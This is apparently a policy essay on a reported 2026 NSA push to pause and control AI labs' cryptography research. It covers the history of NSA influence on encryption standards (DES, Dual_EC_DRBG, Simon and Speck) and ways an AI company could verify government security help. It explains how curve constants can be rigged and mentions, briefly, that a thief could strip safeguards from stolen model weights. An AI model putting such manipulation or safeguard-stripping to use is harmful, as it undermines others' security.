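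The secrecy about the algorithms has caused its own problems. The announcement made the price of bitcoin fall steeply, because owners prove that their coins are theirs with elliptic-curve signatures. Google and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, sped up their move to stronger encryption, as the government wanted. But Soghoian fears a rush like the one to fix computers before the year 2000, but without the years of planning and testing that one had. A hospital that uses both RSA and P-256 doesn't know which to replace first, and hurried changes to important networks can shut them down.

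The government can reasonably answer that naming an algorithm tells attackers where to look. That argument is stronger if attackers could quickly repeat the discovery with their own AI, and weaker once the likely target has been in the news for days.

### Did the NSA already know?

The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". Only people with access to classified information can say whether the NSA had found them first. Soghoian notes that the agency claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, and that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War.

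Intelligence agencies have been ahead of outside researchers before, as the NSA was with differential cryptanalysis and the flaw in SHA-0. Mathematicians at Britain's GCHQ invented public-key encryption, including a version of RSA, in the early 1970s, and the agency kept their work secret until 1997. An agency may therefore have known for decades about a method that outsiders think is new.

In 2015 the NSA stopped approving the P-256 curve for national security systems and kept only a larger curve, P-384. The agency may have known of a weakness that affected the smaller curve more, but it could just as plausibly have wanted the bigger safety margin of longer keys, which is an ordinary precaution for military secrets.

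The NSA's behaviour in 2026 doesn't settle the matter either. VandeHei wrote that the companies' progress "spooked" the agency. It would have been alarmed to learn of a weakness in systems that Americans use, but also to learn that companies had found a weakness it was already exploiting, because others might soon find it too and foreign targets might change their encryption.

If the NSA did know, the weaknesses should have gone through the equities process, but any decision to keep them secret would be classified. The NSA also generated P-256, so a weakness in that curve would revive the old suspicion that the agency deliberately chose a weak one. That would be a much more serious charge than keeping a discovery secret, and nobody has published evidence for it. If Valsorda is right that the attack affects 256-bit curves generally, that would count against the charge, because people outside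 the NSA designed some of those curves.

### The rules the NSA proposed

According to Reuters' sources, the NSA has shown AI companies proposed rules that would outlast the pause. People in the AI industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work. Companies would have to limit customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms. The NSA might also require that it see any significant codebreaking result first.

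Reuters could not find out whether these would be formal requirements, how widely they would apply, or which agency would enforce them. The Commerce Department, not the NSA, has traditionally controlled exports of American cryptography. The government usually requires clearances for people who work on its own secrets, and has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. It could write a clearance requirement into contracts with the companies, but how it could impose one on a mathematician who has never worked for the government or seen its secrets is less obvious.

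The clearance rule would have the largest effect on staff. AI companies employ researchers from around the world, and most foreigners can't get a US clearance, so the companies would have to seek exemptions or give the work to Americans. One of Reuters' sources said that the government might classify some foreign cryptographers' own work, and they would then lose permission to read it. A company might also lose the person who best understands a weakness when it needs to fix it.

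Anthropic and OpenAI have already accepted part of the second proposal. In their joint statement, they said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Such safeguards can also hinder defenders, who ask many of the same questions as attackers. A student who wants to know whether a new cipher is safe, for example, has to try to break it. Restricting only work on the most common algorithms would probably cause less trouble than a general ban, but those algorithms also most need testing.

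The first-look rule raises the NSA's conflict of interest most directly. If an AI company tells the NSA about a weakness before anyone else, the agency can warn the operators of military systems and help plan an orderly repair. It can also use the weakness against foreign targets before the repair begins, and the company could not tell from the agency's silence whether it was doing so.

### Arguments for and against restraint

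One argument for the pause is that the research could be stolen. VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials fear China could do this. If a company finds a way to break encryption, anyone who steals the method can use it without doing the research. The NSA lost its EternalBlue tool to thieves despite having far more experience guarding secrets than an AI company has. VandeHei also notes that the companies are in charge of their own security.

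The other argument for a pause is that organisations need years to replace their encryption, so most would be unprepared for an attack that became public next month. If a pause delays the attack while they switch, fewer people get hurt. Altman's point about the government's strong interest also applies, because a private company can't judge what a weakness would expose in military or diplomatic systems and so shouldn't decide alone when to publish.

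Opponents say a pause in America won't delay the attack much. Anthropic and OpenAI cite the Turing Award-winning cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, because there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

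The companies' own experience supports this. They say they found weaknesses separately, both within what they describe as recent months, but they did not say whether the weaknesses were the same. If two groups could make such discoveries at about the same time with general-purpose models, a third group with a comparable model could probably do it too.

How soon that might happen is disputed. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, and that by some estimates China's models were only 90 days behind America's. The 90 days refer to the general ability of the models, which the companies went on improving during the pause, so the figures don't mean that Anthropic lost two-thirds of its lead. Anthropic could resume its cryptography research with a better model than it had in October. The real loss is in knowledge of particular weaknesses, and nobody outside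 the companies can measure that loss.

A pause also stops useful work. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* that limits on finding weaknesses could leave consumers, businesses and the government more exposed. Castro, writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wants open research combined with responsible disclosure, in which researchers tell those who can fix a problem before telling the public. Geller (2026) reports in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that industry leaders and independent experts also think controls would harm national security.

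This objection is strongest for the new encryption. The government is asking the whole country to adopt post-quantum standards, some of which depend on lattices, just as Anthropic's research has reduced its long-term confidence in part of that mathematics. If the standards have a serious flaw, it is best found before everyone has switched. AI models are among the best tools for finding one, but the leading American models may not be used for this work.

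On 30 November, before most of the news about the pause came out, Matt Blaze defended Anthropic's search for disruptive results. Blaze, who had found the flaw in Clipper's access field, wrote that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers" (Blaze, 2026). Cryptographers trust a cipher only after many capable people have failed to break it, so trying to break ciphers is also how they establish security.

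The two sides are partly arguing about different things. The risk of theft is a good reason to store dangerous results securely and show them to few people, which the companies say they are doing. It's a weaker reason to stop looking for weaknesses, which exist whether or not Americans find them. The need for time supports a short pause while the owners of the most important systems switch, but the government's final deadline is 2035, and researchers in other countries won't wait until then. The case for permanent clearances is therefore much weaker than the case for asking companies to hold back a particular result for a few months.

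### The NSA's denial

On 8 December the NSA gave reporters a statement about its work with AI companies. It said that foreign intelligence services were "actively targeting" the companies' "models, research, and people", and that it was helping the companies defend themselves. *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats* (Lotz, 2026) quotes the agency's response to the recent stories: "The NSA is not slowing down advances in technology, contrary to reports".

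The denial doesn't address the main claim, because the NSA could have asked three companies to stop one kind of research and still believe that it wasn't slowing technology as a whole. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the agency did not say whether it had asked the companies to pause or narrow their cryptography work. Reuters asked for further comment but received no immediate reply, according to *US NSA says it is collaborating with AI firms* (The Straits Times, 2026).

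The offer to defend the companies still deserves to be taken seriously. If foreign spies are after the companies' research, the NSA is well placed to know, and its help could reduce the danger officials cite as a reason for the pause. The agency didn't say what the help consists of.

### Reviewing academic papers, 1977 to 1981

The NSA had a similar argument with universities almost 50 years earlier, when academics began to publish serious work on cryptography. It started in July 1977, when the NSA employee Joseph Meyer sent his warning about arms-export law. Magazine readers had requested copies of the first RSA paper, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology took legal advice and didn't mail them until December. At a conference in October 1977, Hellman presented two of his students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers thought they could defend a professor more easily, according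 to Stanford Magazine.

Meyer had acted on his own, but in April 1978 the patent office ordered George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, to keep his design for an encryption device secret. He faced up to two years in prison if he discussed it. His university protested publicly, and the government lifted the order in June. The government also imposed a similar order on a group of Seattle inventors who had designed a voice scrambler, and later withdrew it.

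These orders applied to inventions for which someone had sought a patent. The government had much less power over ordinary research papers. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that requiring researchers to get a licence under the export rules before publishing cryptographic ideas would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

The NSA could also influence research by funding it. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, that it would not pay for part of his proposed research because the NSA wanted to fund it. Adleman refused NSA funding because he feared that the agency could then classify his results.

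Admiral Inman, the NSA's director, thought unrestricted publication could damage both American codebreaking and the security of American codes. At his request, the American Council on Education, an association of universities, formed a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected a compulsory review system and in February 1981 recommended a voluntary one. Authors would send papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency would explain any changes it wanted. A committee with most members chosen outside the NSA would advise on disputes, but an author who disagreed could still publish.

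Davida dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint would hold back research that banks and other civilians needed to protect their data, and that the NSA should do its job by staying ahead of everyone else. Supporters could reply that the scheme let the agency point out a real danger without giving it a veto, and that it might prevent Congress from passing something worse.

The scheme had little effect. Some authors submitted their papers, the NSA seldom objected, and academic cryptography grew quickly through the 1980s. A dispute in 1989 showed how weak such controls had become. Xerox decided not to publish Ralph Merkle's paper on fast ciphers after the NSA objected. But someone gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer who later helped found EFF, and he posted it on the internet.

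An American review also could not have stopped the most important mathematical attacks on DES, because academics in Israel and Japan published them. This supports Soghoian's argument about foreign research, but the NSA now has an advantage it lacked in 1981, when a good mathematician needed little more than paper and a modest computer. The discoveries of 2026 came from unreleased models that only a few companies can afford to build, so officials can reach most of the leading American researchers by calling three companies.

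| | The 1981 scheme | The 2026 proposals, as Reuters reported them |
|---|---|---|
| Who would be affected | Academic authors | AI companies, their staff and their customers |
| What the NSA would see | Papers ready for publication | Significant codebreaking results |
| Limits on doing the research | None | Clearances for sensitive work and restrictions on customers |
| Freedom to refuse | Yes | Unknown |
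| Outside advice on disputes | A mixed committee | None reported |

The study group met for months and published its reasoning along with Davida's dissent, while the public learned about the 2026 proposals from unnamed people. The professors of 1981 could also ignore the NSA's advice with little consequence, because universities did not need the agency's approval for anything else they wanted to publish. An AI company may find it harder to refuse a request from the NSA when the agency is also helping to decide whether the company's next model needs closer scrutiny.

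## Ways to accept the agency's help without relying on its word

An AI company may find it hard to refuse the NSA outright, but it can still be careful about which help it accepts and on what terms. Cryptographers have had the same problem for decades, because the agency knows a great deal about codes and some of its advice has been good. Many came to prefer checkable help, meaning advice the recipient can confirm is safe even if the adviser is hostile.

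Suppose the NSA advises a bank to use longer RSA keys. The bank can do so without trusting the agency, because a longer RSA key is no easier to break than a shorter one. The bank could use the longer keys safely even if the agency had a secret reason for recommending them. But if the agency supplies two unexplained points, as it did with P and Q in Dual_EC_DRBG, the bank can't find out whether they are safe by testing them.

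### Constants made from a public seed

Hashing a published seed works well for generating a point like Q, because even a designer who tries a million seeds doesn't know the secret number for any of the resulting points.

The method is weaker when the designer is choosing the curve. In the equation y² = x³ − 3x + b, for example, a hashed seed can supply b. Suppose the designer knows a secret attack that works on one curve in a million. They can try seeds until one produces a weak curve, then publish only that seed. Other people can repeat the calculation and get the same curve, but they won't know about the seeds the designer threw away. Some cryptographers still distrust the curves that the NSA generated for NIST because the agency never explained how it chose the seeds.

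Bernstein and Lange give the odds in *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016). If a secret attack works on a fraction ε of curves and the designer can choose among N of them, the chance that at least one is weak is

1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

For an attack that works on one curve in a million, this gives:

| Curves the designer can try | Chance of finding a weak one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
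| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

In *How to manipulate curve standards* (2014), Bernstein, Chou and colleagues showed that a curve's designer has more freedom than it seems, even when the seed comes from a famous number that nobody could have rigged, such as π. They called their project BADA55, after a string of hexadecimal digits that they placed in the coefficients of curves whose seeds looked respectable.

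If a designer has to choose from 20 famous numbers, 10 hash functions, 10 ways of writing the number as bits, 10 ways of turning the hash into a coefficient and 50 rules for what to do when a curve fails a safety test, there are a million combinations, any one of which would look natural on its own.

The designer's freedom therefore depends on what the public will accept. The published version, *How to Manipulate Curve Standards* (2015), estimates that a designer working under rules like those of Brainpool, a German-led project with unusually strict procedures, could still exploit a weakness that affects one curve in a million. The estimate assumes that the designer knows of a class of weak curves that nobody else does. There is no public evidence that such a class exists.

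Brainpool's curves also had an embarrassing flaw. In the 256-bit curve, the last 24 hexadecimal digits of one coefficient are the same as the first 24 of the other, which would almost never happen with random numbers. The BADA55 Research Team also found that Brainpool's standard procedure didn't produce its standard curves. The cause was a complicated method of preparing the inputs to the hash function. No attack is known to follow from it, but a published procedure protects users only if somebody repeats it.

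Designers can reduce their own freedom by fixing every step of the procedure before anyone knows the seed. Several rival organisations can then each commit to a random number, reveal the numbers together and hash the combination. If at least one is honest, the others cannot steer the result.

### Open competitions

A competition gives many outsiders a reason to look for mistakes. When NIST chose the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) between 1997 and 2000, the designers of the 15 entries improved their chances by breaking the others. A group of them found an attack on Magenta, Deutsche Telekom's entry, during the conference where the company presented it. The NSA reviewed the five finalists and told NIST that all were secure enough for unclassified government data. NIST could use this opinion without depending on it, because academics had spent two years studying the same designs.

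NIST ran its search for post-quantum cryptography in a similar way. It asked for entries in 2016 and published its first three standards in August 2024. One of them, ML-KEM, lets two computers agree on a secret key and is now the main replacement for elliptic curves in that role. Kostyuk and Landau attribute the fact that approved standards are rarely broken largely to this kind of public examination before adoption.

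The post-quantum competition exposed flaws in two schemes before NIST standardised either, but only after both had survived more than four years of attempts to break them. In February 2022 a researcher broke Rainbow, a finalist for digital signatures, in a weekend on a laptop. That July, two academics in Belgium broke SIKE, a method of exchanging keys, in about an hour on a single processor core. NIST had selected SIKE for further study less than a month earlier.

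A competition can therefore reveal only the attacks that outsiders find and choose to publish. An agency that knew a secret attack on one entry could keep quiet and let that entry win. Later research can also weaken an entry. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that Anthropic's lattice research affected the mathematics behind ML-KEM and a related signature standard.

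Someone also has to pick the winner. Bernstein, who helped design a competing entry, has accused NIST of miscalculating the strength of the smallest version of ML-KEM. Anyone can check his arithmetic and NIST's, but outsiders could not check the NSA's reasons for choosing Q.

### Asking designers to explain themselves

In 2013 the NSA published Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for devices with very little computing power. The NSA later said that its researchers began work on them in 2011 and that the United States proposed them to ISO in autumn 2014 so that the military could buy secure equipment commercially.

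The NSA's original paper on Simon and Speck described the ciphers and their speed but did not analyze their security and explained little about the designers' choices. Delegates from several countries, including American allies, wanted to know more. Tomer Ashur, a researcher in Belgium, took part in the discussions. *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*, which he wrote with Luykx, begins with Dual_EC_DRBG, the earlier NSA design that ISO had adopted.

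In 2017 the NSA published notes on the design and agreed to drop the smaller versions, which had the shortest keys. It also assured ISO that it was "not aware of any cryptanalytic technique" that would let it or anyone else exploit either cipher. Nobody outside the agency could check that. The design notes were more useful, but critics thought they left important choices unexplained. In April 2018, after three and a half years of argument, ISO rejected both ciphers.

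ISO may have turned down good ciphers. Academics have studied Simon and Speck intensively, and nobody has published a practical attack on the full versions. The same policy of requiring designers to explain their choices would also have excluded the DES S-boxes, the best part of the NSA's contribution, because IBM kept their design rules secret at the agency's request. A dishonest designer could still meet the requirement with a convincing explanation that left out the real reason for a choice.

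Despite the refusal, another part of ISO published separate standards in November 2018 for using the two ciphers in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in warehouses, according to NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update*.

Even so, it is sensible for a buyer with alternatives to demand reasons. ISO already had other ciphers for small devices, so it lost little by waiting for a better explanation. A company with no other source of advice would lose more by waiting.

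### Combining an old method with a new one

Hybrid encryption combines two methods so that an attacker has to break both. It is useful during the move to post-quantum cryptography because people doubt the two methods for different reasons. Elliptic curves have had decades of study, but a quantum computer could break them. ML-KEM should resist quantum computers, but cryptographers have had less time to look for ordinary mathematical attacks on it.

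Kwiatkowski, Kampanakis and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Quantum Traditional (PQ/T) Hybrid Key Agreement Mechanisms for TLS 1.3*, set out how this works for web connections. The most common version combines ML-KEM with Curve25519:

1. The browser makes a temporary key pair for each method and sends the server both public keys. The ML-KEM key takes 1,184 bytes and the elliptic-curve key takes 32.
2. The server combines the browser's elliptic-curve key with a temporary one of its own to get a 32-byte secret, s₁. It uses the ML-KEM key to create another 32-byte secret, s₂, and an encrypted message from which the browser can recover it.
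3. The server sends back that message (1,088 bytes) and its own elliptic-curve public key (32 bytes). The browser can now calculate both secrets.
4. Both sides join the secrets into one 64-byte string, s₂ followed by s₁. They put this through a hash-based function, along with a record of the messages they have exchanged, to produce the session keys.

An attacker who breaks the elliptic curve learns s₁ but still has to find s₂, which has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Likewise, breaking ML-KEM reveals s₂ but not s₁. Adding the elliptic curve to ML-KEM increases the data by 64 bytes in total, or about 3%.

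The protection disappears if both methods depend on the same broken part, and both take their random numbers from the same generator. ML-KEM also reveals some of those numbers to the other side, because the server draws 32 random bytes to create s₂ and the browser recovers them exactly. If the server used Dual_EC_DRBG, an attacker who knew its trapdoor could connect as an ordinary visitor, read those bytes, work out the generator's state and predict the keys for other people's connections. Kwiatkowski and colleagues warn about this, citing the Dual_EC_DRBG experiments. A hybrid of this kind also doesn't protect digital signatures, which need their own replacement.

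### The dispute over using ML-KEM alone

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a volunteer body, writes many of the internet's protocols. It works by "rough consensus", which the chairs of each working group judge without a formal vote. In April 2025 the chairs of the TLS group announced that the group would adopt a specification for ML-KEM without an elliptic curve. Bernstein appealed, but a senior official who reviewed the decision agreed with the chairs, according to the IETF.

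Bernstein accused the NSA of trying to buy the IETF's endorsement of weakened encryption. The agency's rules for national security systems call for ML-KEM alone, so companies that want military contracts have a reason to support that choice. By August 2026 his series of posts on the subject had reached *NSA and IETF, part 9* (cr.yp.to, 2026).

In December 2025 the chairs concluded in the IETF's *WG Last Call* that the group lacked consensus to publish the specification as it stood. More participants favoured publication than opposed it, but many wanted a clearer statement of how the specification compared with hybrids. After two more rounds of comments, the chairs declared rough consensus in July 2026.

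In *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, security consultant Ivezic (2026) reports that the chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among established participants and people with demonstrated expertise. When a European Commission official asked how they had weighed the responses, the chairs declined to release further analysis. Ivezic thought the decision defensible but criticised the chairs for giving a figure that nobody could reproduce.

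Supporters of publication made several good points. Radio and mobile-phone standards bodies had asked for a stable specification to cite, and some software already used ML-KEM alone. A single method also means less code. In *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, a mailing-list discussion, Salz (2026) complained that opponents ignored the burden of switching a second time, from hybrids to ML-KEM alone. Huitema (2026) pointed out that the IETF already preferred hybrids. It had marked the Curve25519 hybrid "recommended", whereas the specification for ML-KEM alone would be informational and carry no recommendation.

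Opponents thought few buyers would notice the difference. Tanja Lange warned that people would take publication as an endorsement, whatever was written in the official register of methods. Lee (2026) argued that a hybrid provided extra security while adding 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing time. Nobody in the dispute claimed to have broken ML-KEM. But spies can record traffic now, so a later break would expose every recorded conversation that had relied on ML-KEM alone.

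*ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) was still a draft that September. In the draft, Connolly told implementers to weigh their own security and performance needs before choosing.

The opponents have the better argument for ordinary web traffic. The NSA may prefer ML-KEM alone only because it is confident in the method and wants simpler equipment, but someone who uses a hybrid doesn't have to decide whether to believe that. If the agency is right about ML-KEM, the user has wasted a few bytes. Ivezic (2026) notes in *NIST IR 8547 Final* that companies that sell to civilian agencies will also be able to get hybrids certified under the transition plan NIST published in October 2026.

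### Recording what the NSA contributed

After the 2014 review, NIST rewrote its procedures for developing standards and published the final version in 2016. It committed to working openly, keeping better records and identifying the NSA's contributions to its publications, which had been easy to miss in the 2006 random-number standard.

Disclosing which parts of a standard came from an adviser with mixed motives lets outsiders examine those parts more closely. If NIST had labelled the constants P and Q as the NSA's in 2006, more people might have asked how the agency generated them. But a label doesn't make a constant safe, and a record of official comments may leave out informal conversations.

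Outsiders also need access to the records. In 2022 Bernstein sued the government under freedom of information law for documents on the NSA's role in the post-quantum competition. NIST can say that it made its own decisions, but people who suspect NSA influence will want to see the correspondence.

### Safeguards for an AI company

An AI company can ask for advice in writing, with reasons that its own engineers can assess. If the NSA recommends a setting for the machines that store model weights, the engineers can try it on a test system and look for any new vulnerability. If the agency publishes the advice, as it does with much of its guidance, engineers at other companies can examine it too. The company can still keep the layout of its own defences secret.

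To repeat the NSA's tests of a model, the company needs the prompts, the model version, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the scoring rule. The number of attempts matters because a model may succeed on one try and fail on the next. If the NSA reports that a model broke into a test network in 30% of attempts, and the company gets no successes in ten, something is probably wrong, because ten straight failures would happen only 3% of the time if the reported rate were correct. If the reported rate is 5%, ten straight failures would happen 60% of the time, and the company would need about 70 attempts without a success to be similarly confident that something is wrong.

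The government's current testing programme uses classified tests, which makes the results harder to check. A few company employees with security clearances could repeat the tests, or the NSA could provide unclassified tasks of similar difficulty. If neither is possible, the company has only the agency's word for the result.

It would help if CAISI or its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, also tested the model. Each should report its results before seeing the NSA's. Both belong to governments that work closely with the NSA, so they are not fully independent, but neither has the job of breaking foreign codes. They also need to write their own tests, because matching results from the NSA's tests would not be independent confirmation. Dual_EC_DRBG had the same problem when three standards bodies adopted it from largely the same group of people.

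The company should also give the NSA only the access that a task requires. Testers can usually find out whether a model can hack by sending it prompts and reading its answers, while the weights stay on the company's computers. Limiting the data sent out over the testers' connection would make stealing the weights that way much slower. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which would take about 27 years to copy at 100 megabytes a day. The limit wouldn't stop someone from using the model's answers to train an imitation, so the company would have to watch for that separately.

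The same principle applies to defending the company's network. If the NSA knows which internet addresses a foreign hacking group uses, it can give the company a list, and the company can search its own records for them without giving the agency an account on the network. If the agency's staff have to examine a machine, the company can give them a copy of the relevant data or a temporary read-only account.

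Finally, the company should keep its own log of what the agency's staff do, on a system they can't alter. One way to make tampering obvious is to have each entry include a hash of everything before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ).

Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later hash. If the company regularly gives the latest hash to an outside auditor, neither the agency nor a dishonest employee can rewrite the log unnoticed. The log would record the prompts analysts sent, but not what they did with the answers. If the NSA runs the model on its own computers, the company has no log unless the agency provides one.

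### Warnings that a company cannot check

Companies can't check some of the NSA's most valuable help. Suppose the agency warns a company that a foreign intelligence service has recruited one of the company's engineers, but won't explain how it knows. The evidence may come from an intercepted message, and the NSA could lose its source by revealing it. The company could ask for a cleared executive to see the evidence, but that person might be unable to discuss it with the colleagues best able to spot a mistake.

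The company can still choose a response that would be reasonable even if the warning were wrong. It can require two people to approve any copying of weights, replace old passwords and review who has access to what. These measures protect against any dishonest employee and don't single anyone out. Dismissing the engineer is different, because if the warning were false, an innocent person would lose their job and the company would lose a valuable employee.

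The cryptography warnings of December 2026 pose a similar problem, because outsiders can't yet judge how serious the discoveries are. Soghoian writes that, as he understands it, the people who know the details are sworn to secrecy and risk losing access to further information if they speak. He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them talk, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly.

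But they can judge much of the advice. A company that adds ML-KEM to its existing elliptic-curve encryption keeps the protection it already had, even if the NSA has exaggerated the threat or has a secret attack on ML-KEM. The main risk is that engineers in a hurry will break something, so there is reason to test the change carefully and start with the most sensitive data.

Reassurances are harder to deal with than warnings. A company that reports a weakness to the NSA can't confirm that the agency isn't exploiting it. The company can rely less on the agency's word if it tells the people who can fix the weakness at the same time as it tells the NSA, and sets a date for publication. The first-look rule that the NSA has reportedly proposed could take away that option.

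## Does the encryption record carry over to AI security?

When a company can't check the NSA's help, it has to judge the agency by its motives and its past conduct. Supporters of partnership start with the motives:

1. The NSA wants to keep the weights of American AI models away from China and other rivals.
2. It knows about foreign spies' targets and methods that companies can't see for themselves.
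3. Its help therefore makes the companies more secure.

The agency made much the same case in its December statement, which Lotz quotes. It said that working together would let companies develop their technology "at full speed with confidence". Critics start with the record:

1. The NSA weakened encryption that it had offered to help protect.
2. Outsiders couldn't tell at the time.
3. The agency still has the incentives that led it to do this.
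4. Companies should therefore give its assurances little weight.

Both conclusions could be right. A company could use the NSA's help and ignore its assurances, as long as its engineers can test what they receive. The harder cases involve help that nobody outside the agency can test, where it matters whether the NSA would gain anything by leaving an AI company vulnerable.

### Would the NSA gain from a weakness?

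Suppose the NSA knows of a weakness in an American product. Let V be the value of the intelligence it could collect through the weakness, L the loss it would suffer if a rival exploited the same weakness, and p the chance of that happening. An agency that weighed only these things would leave the weakness alone if

V > p × L.

With encryption, V was large because foreign governments and companies used the same products as Americans. The NSA also had ways to keep p low. In 1977 few organisations could afford to search for a 56-bit DES key, and Dual_EC_DRBG seemed safe from anyone who didn't know the secret number. But in the long run p was higher than it looked. By 1998 a non-profit was searching for DES keys, and the Juniper intruders didn't need the secret number because they replaced the constant.

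Unlike a flaw in an encryption standard, a hole in the machines that store OpenAI's weights doesn't let the NSA read any foreign government's messages. It might let the agency copy the model, but the agency can usually get access by asking or paying, so V is close to zero. L, however, is large. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, RAND, 2024) calls the weights an AI organisation's "crown jewels" and warns that a thief would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". China could strip the safeguards from a stolen model and use it to look for flaws in American military networks. It could also practise tricking the model before trying the same tricks on the NSA's copy.

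The strongest part of the case for partnership is the claim that the NSA wants to keep model weights from rivals, and official policy fits that claim. A presidential memo of June 2026 told national security agencies to guard frontier models and their data centres from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

An important exception is that, although a model's weights belong to one company, much of the software guarding them is used worldwide. American and Chinese AI developers use many of the same operating systems and open-source programming libraries. If the NSA finds a flaw in one of these, reporting it protects OpenAI but also closes a way into a Chinese developer's network. V is then large again, and the agency faces the same choice as it does with a flaw in a popular router.

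### What else the NSA may want

AI companies also hold data that the NSA might want. People abroad tell American chatbots about their work, money and plans. The NSA collects foreign communications, so a poorly protected store of these conversations would be as useful to it as a weak cipher. The encryption record therefore applies here almost unchanged.

The companies also learn about flaws in other people's software. If a developer's model finds hundreds of them, any intelligence service would like to see the list before the manufacturers do. DiMolfetta, citing the *New York Times*, reports that the NSA has been trying out versions of Anthropic's Mythos model, both to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it can find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

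The NSA also wants the models themselves for everyday work. In *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency's cybersecurity chief expects analysts to finish tasks that now take days or weeks "much faster". But a company or another part of the government can interrupt that access. Parts of the agency temporarily lost Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the administration over export controls. That loss gives the NSA a reason to prefer access that nobody else can cut off, such as a copy of the model on its own computers.

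The NSA helped strengthen DES but pushed for a short key, which shows that an agency can want to keep others out of a system while wanting access itself. With AI, it might similarly give excellent advice on stopping thieves but also ask for a connection that lets it watch what foreign users ask the model. There is no public evidence that the NSA has requested such a connection, but its sincere wish to stop Chinese theft doesn't mean it would never want one.

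### What the NSA knows that companies don't

The NSA has information that companies lack, but less of it reaches them than one might expect. For the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) interviewed government officials, AI industry staff and security experts. Some complained that the government's information was irrelevant or impossible to act on, and that too many agencies offered it. One industry expert said it included too many technical details that companies could often get themselves. The expert wanted more assessments that would help executives make decisions, such as how hard a particular country is trying to steal models.

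Secrecy explains some of this, but the government can remove anything that would reveal a source and share the rest, which officials call a tearline. It can also give some company staff security clearances.

Companies may learn more from a government red team, a group that breaks into a network with its owner's permission to find weak points. Some of these teams can imitate Chinese or Russian methods that the government knows from classified intelligence. They can also spend longer on a test. A CISA team spent eight months testing one federal agency, while commercial tests typically last two or three months.

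Red teams also write reports that list a company's worst weaknesses, and once the government has a copy, spies can steal it from either the company or the government. The NSA's loss of EternalBlue shows that this danger is real. Government help can still make a company safer overall, but the case for partnership also depends on that help not creating more weaknesses than it fixes.

### How far the record supports distrust

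The charge that the NSA weakened what it offered to protect is true of the DES key and, on strong evidence, of Dual_EC_DRBG. It fits Clipper less well, because the government announced its access, and it doesn't fit SHA-0 or the Windows certificate flaw, because the agency helped repair both. Nobody can derive a reliable rate of bad advice from these cases, because scandals attract more attention than sound advice, which inflates the apparent rate, and any undiscovered backdoors are missing from the count.

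Outsiders could see the danger in DES and Dual_EC_DRBG but couldn't prove what the NSA intended, so critics who say outsiders couldn't tell are only half right. Diffie and Hellman published their estimate of the cost of a DES search in the year DES became a standard. According to John Kelsey of NIST, Niels Ferguson told the ANSI committee about the Dual_EC_DRBG attack in 2005, a year before NIST approved the algorithm and two years before he and Shumow described it in public. The standards bodies went ahead in both cases. AI companies could be in a worse position, because a classified test hides the technical facts as well as the motive.

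The old incentives remain wherever V is large, since one director still oversees both of the NSA's jobs. But the agency has learned that getting caught makes others distrust its later work. After Dual_EC_DRBG, ISO refused to adopt Simon and Speck, two NSA ciphers with no known serious flaw. If the NSA needs AI companies' cooperation for years, it risks losing that cooperation by cheating them. This risk restrains the agency only if the companies would find out and could then stop cooperating without serious harm to themselves.

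How much an assurance is worth depends on whether the agency would give the same one if it were false. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that a piece of NSA-designed equipment has a backdoor. Suppose also that the agency would always vouch for sound equipment, and would vouch for equipment with a backdoor nine times out of ten. After the agency vouches for the equipment, the chance of a backdoor is still

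(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9%.

The 90% figure is only an illustration, but little in the record suggests it should be much lower. Admiral Inman called the charge that the NSA had weakened DES "totally false", and the agency told the ANSI committee that it had generated the Dual_EC_DRBG points securely.

The NSA's own behaviour is better evidence than its assurances. If it keeps its secrets on the same equipment that it recommends to a company, it presumably believes that China can't break in. But the equipment could still have a backdoor for the NSA. Some of the agency's own devices used Dual_EC_DRBG, and it could use them safely as long as nobody else knew the secret number.

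### Comparing the kinds of help

The incentives and the chances of detection vary with what the agency is offering:

| Kind of help | What the NSA could gain from a weakness | Can the company check? | Closest historical case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Little, though a false warning could push a company towards measures the agency prefers | Rarely | The 1970s warning to IBM about Soviet eavesdropping |
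| Hardening advice | A way to reach users' conversations | Usually, by testing the advice | The correction that turned SHA-0 into SHA-1 |
| Model testing | Early use of the model and a first look at the flaws it finds | Only if it can repeat the tests | EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw the NSA kept secret |
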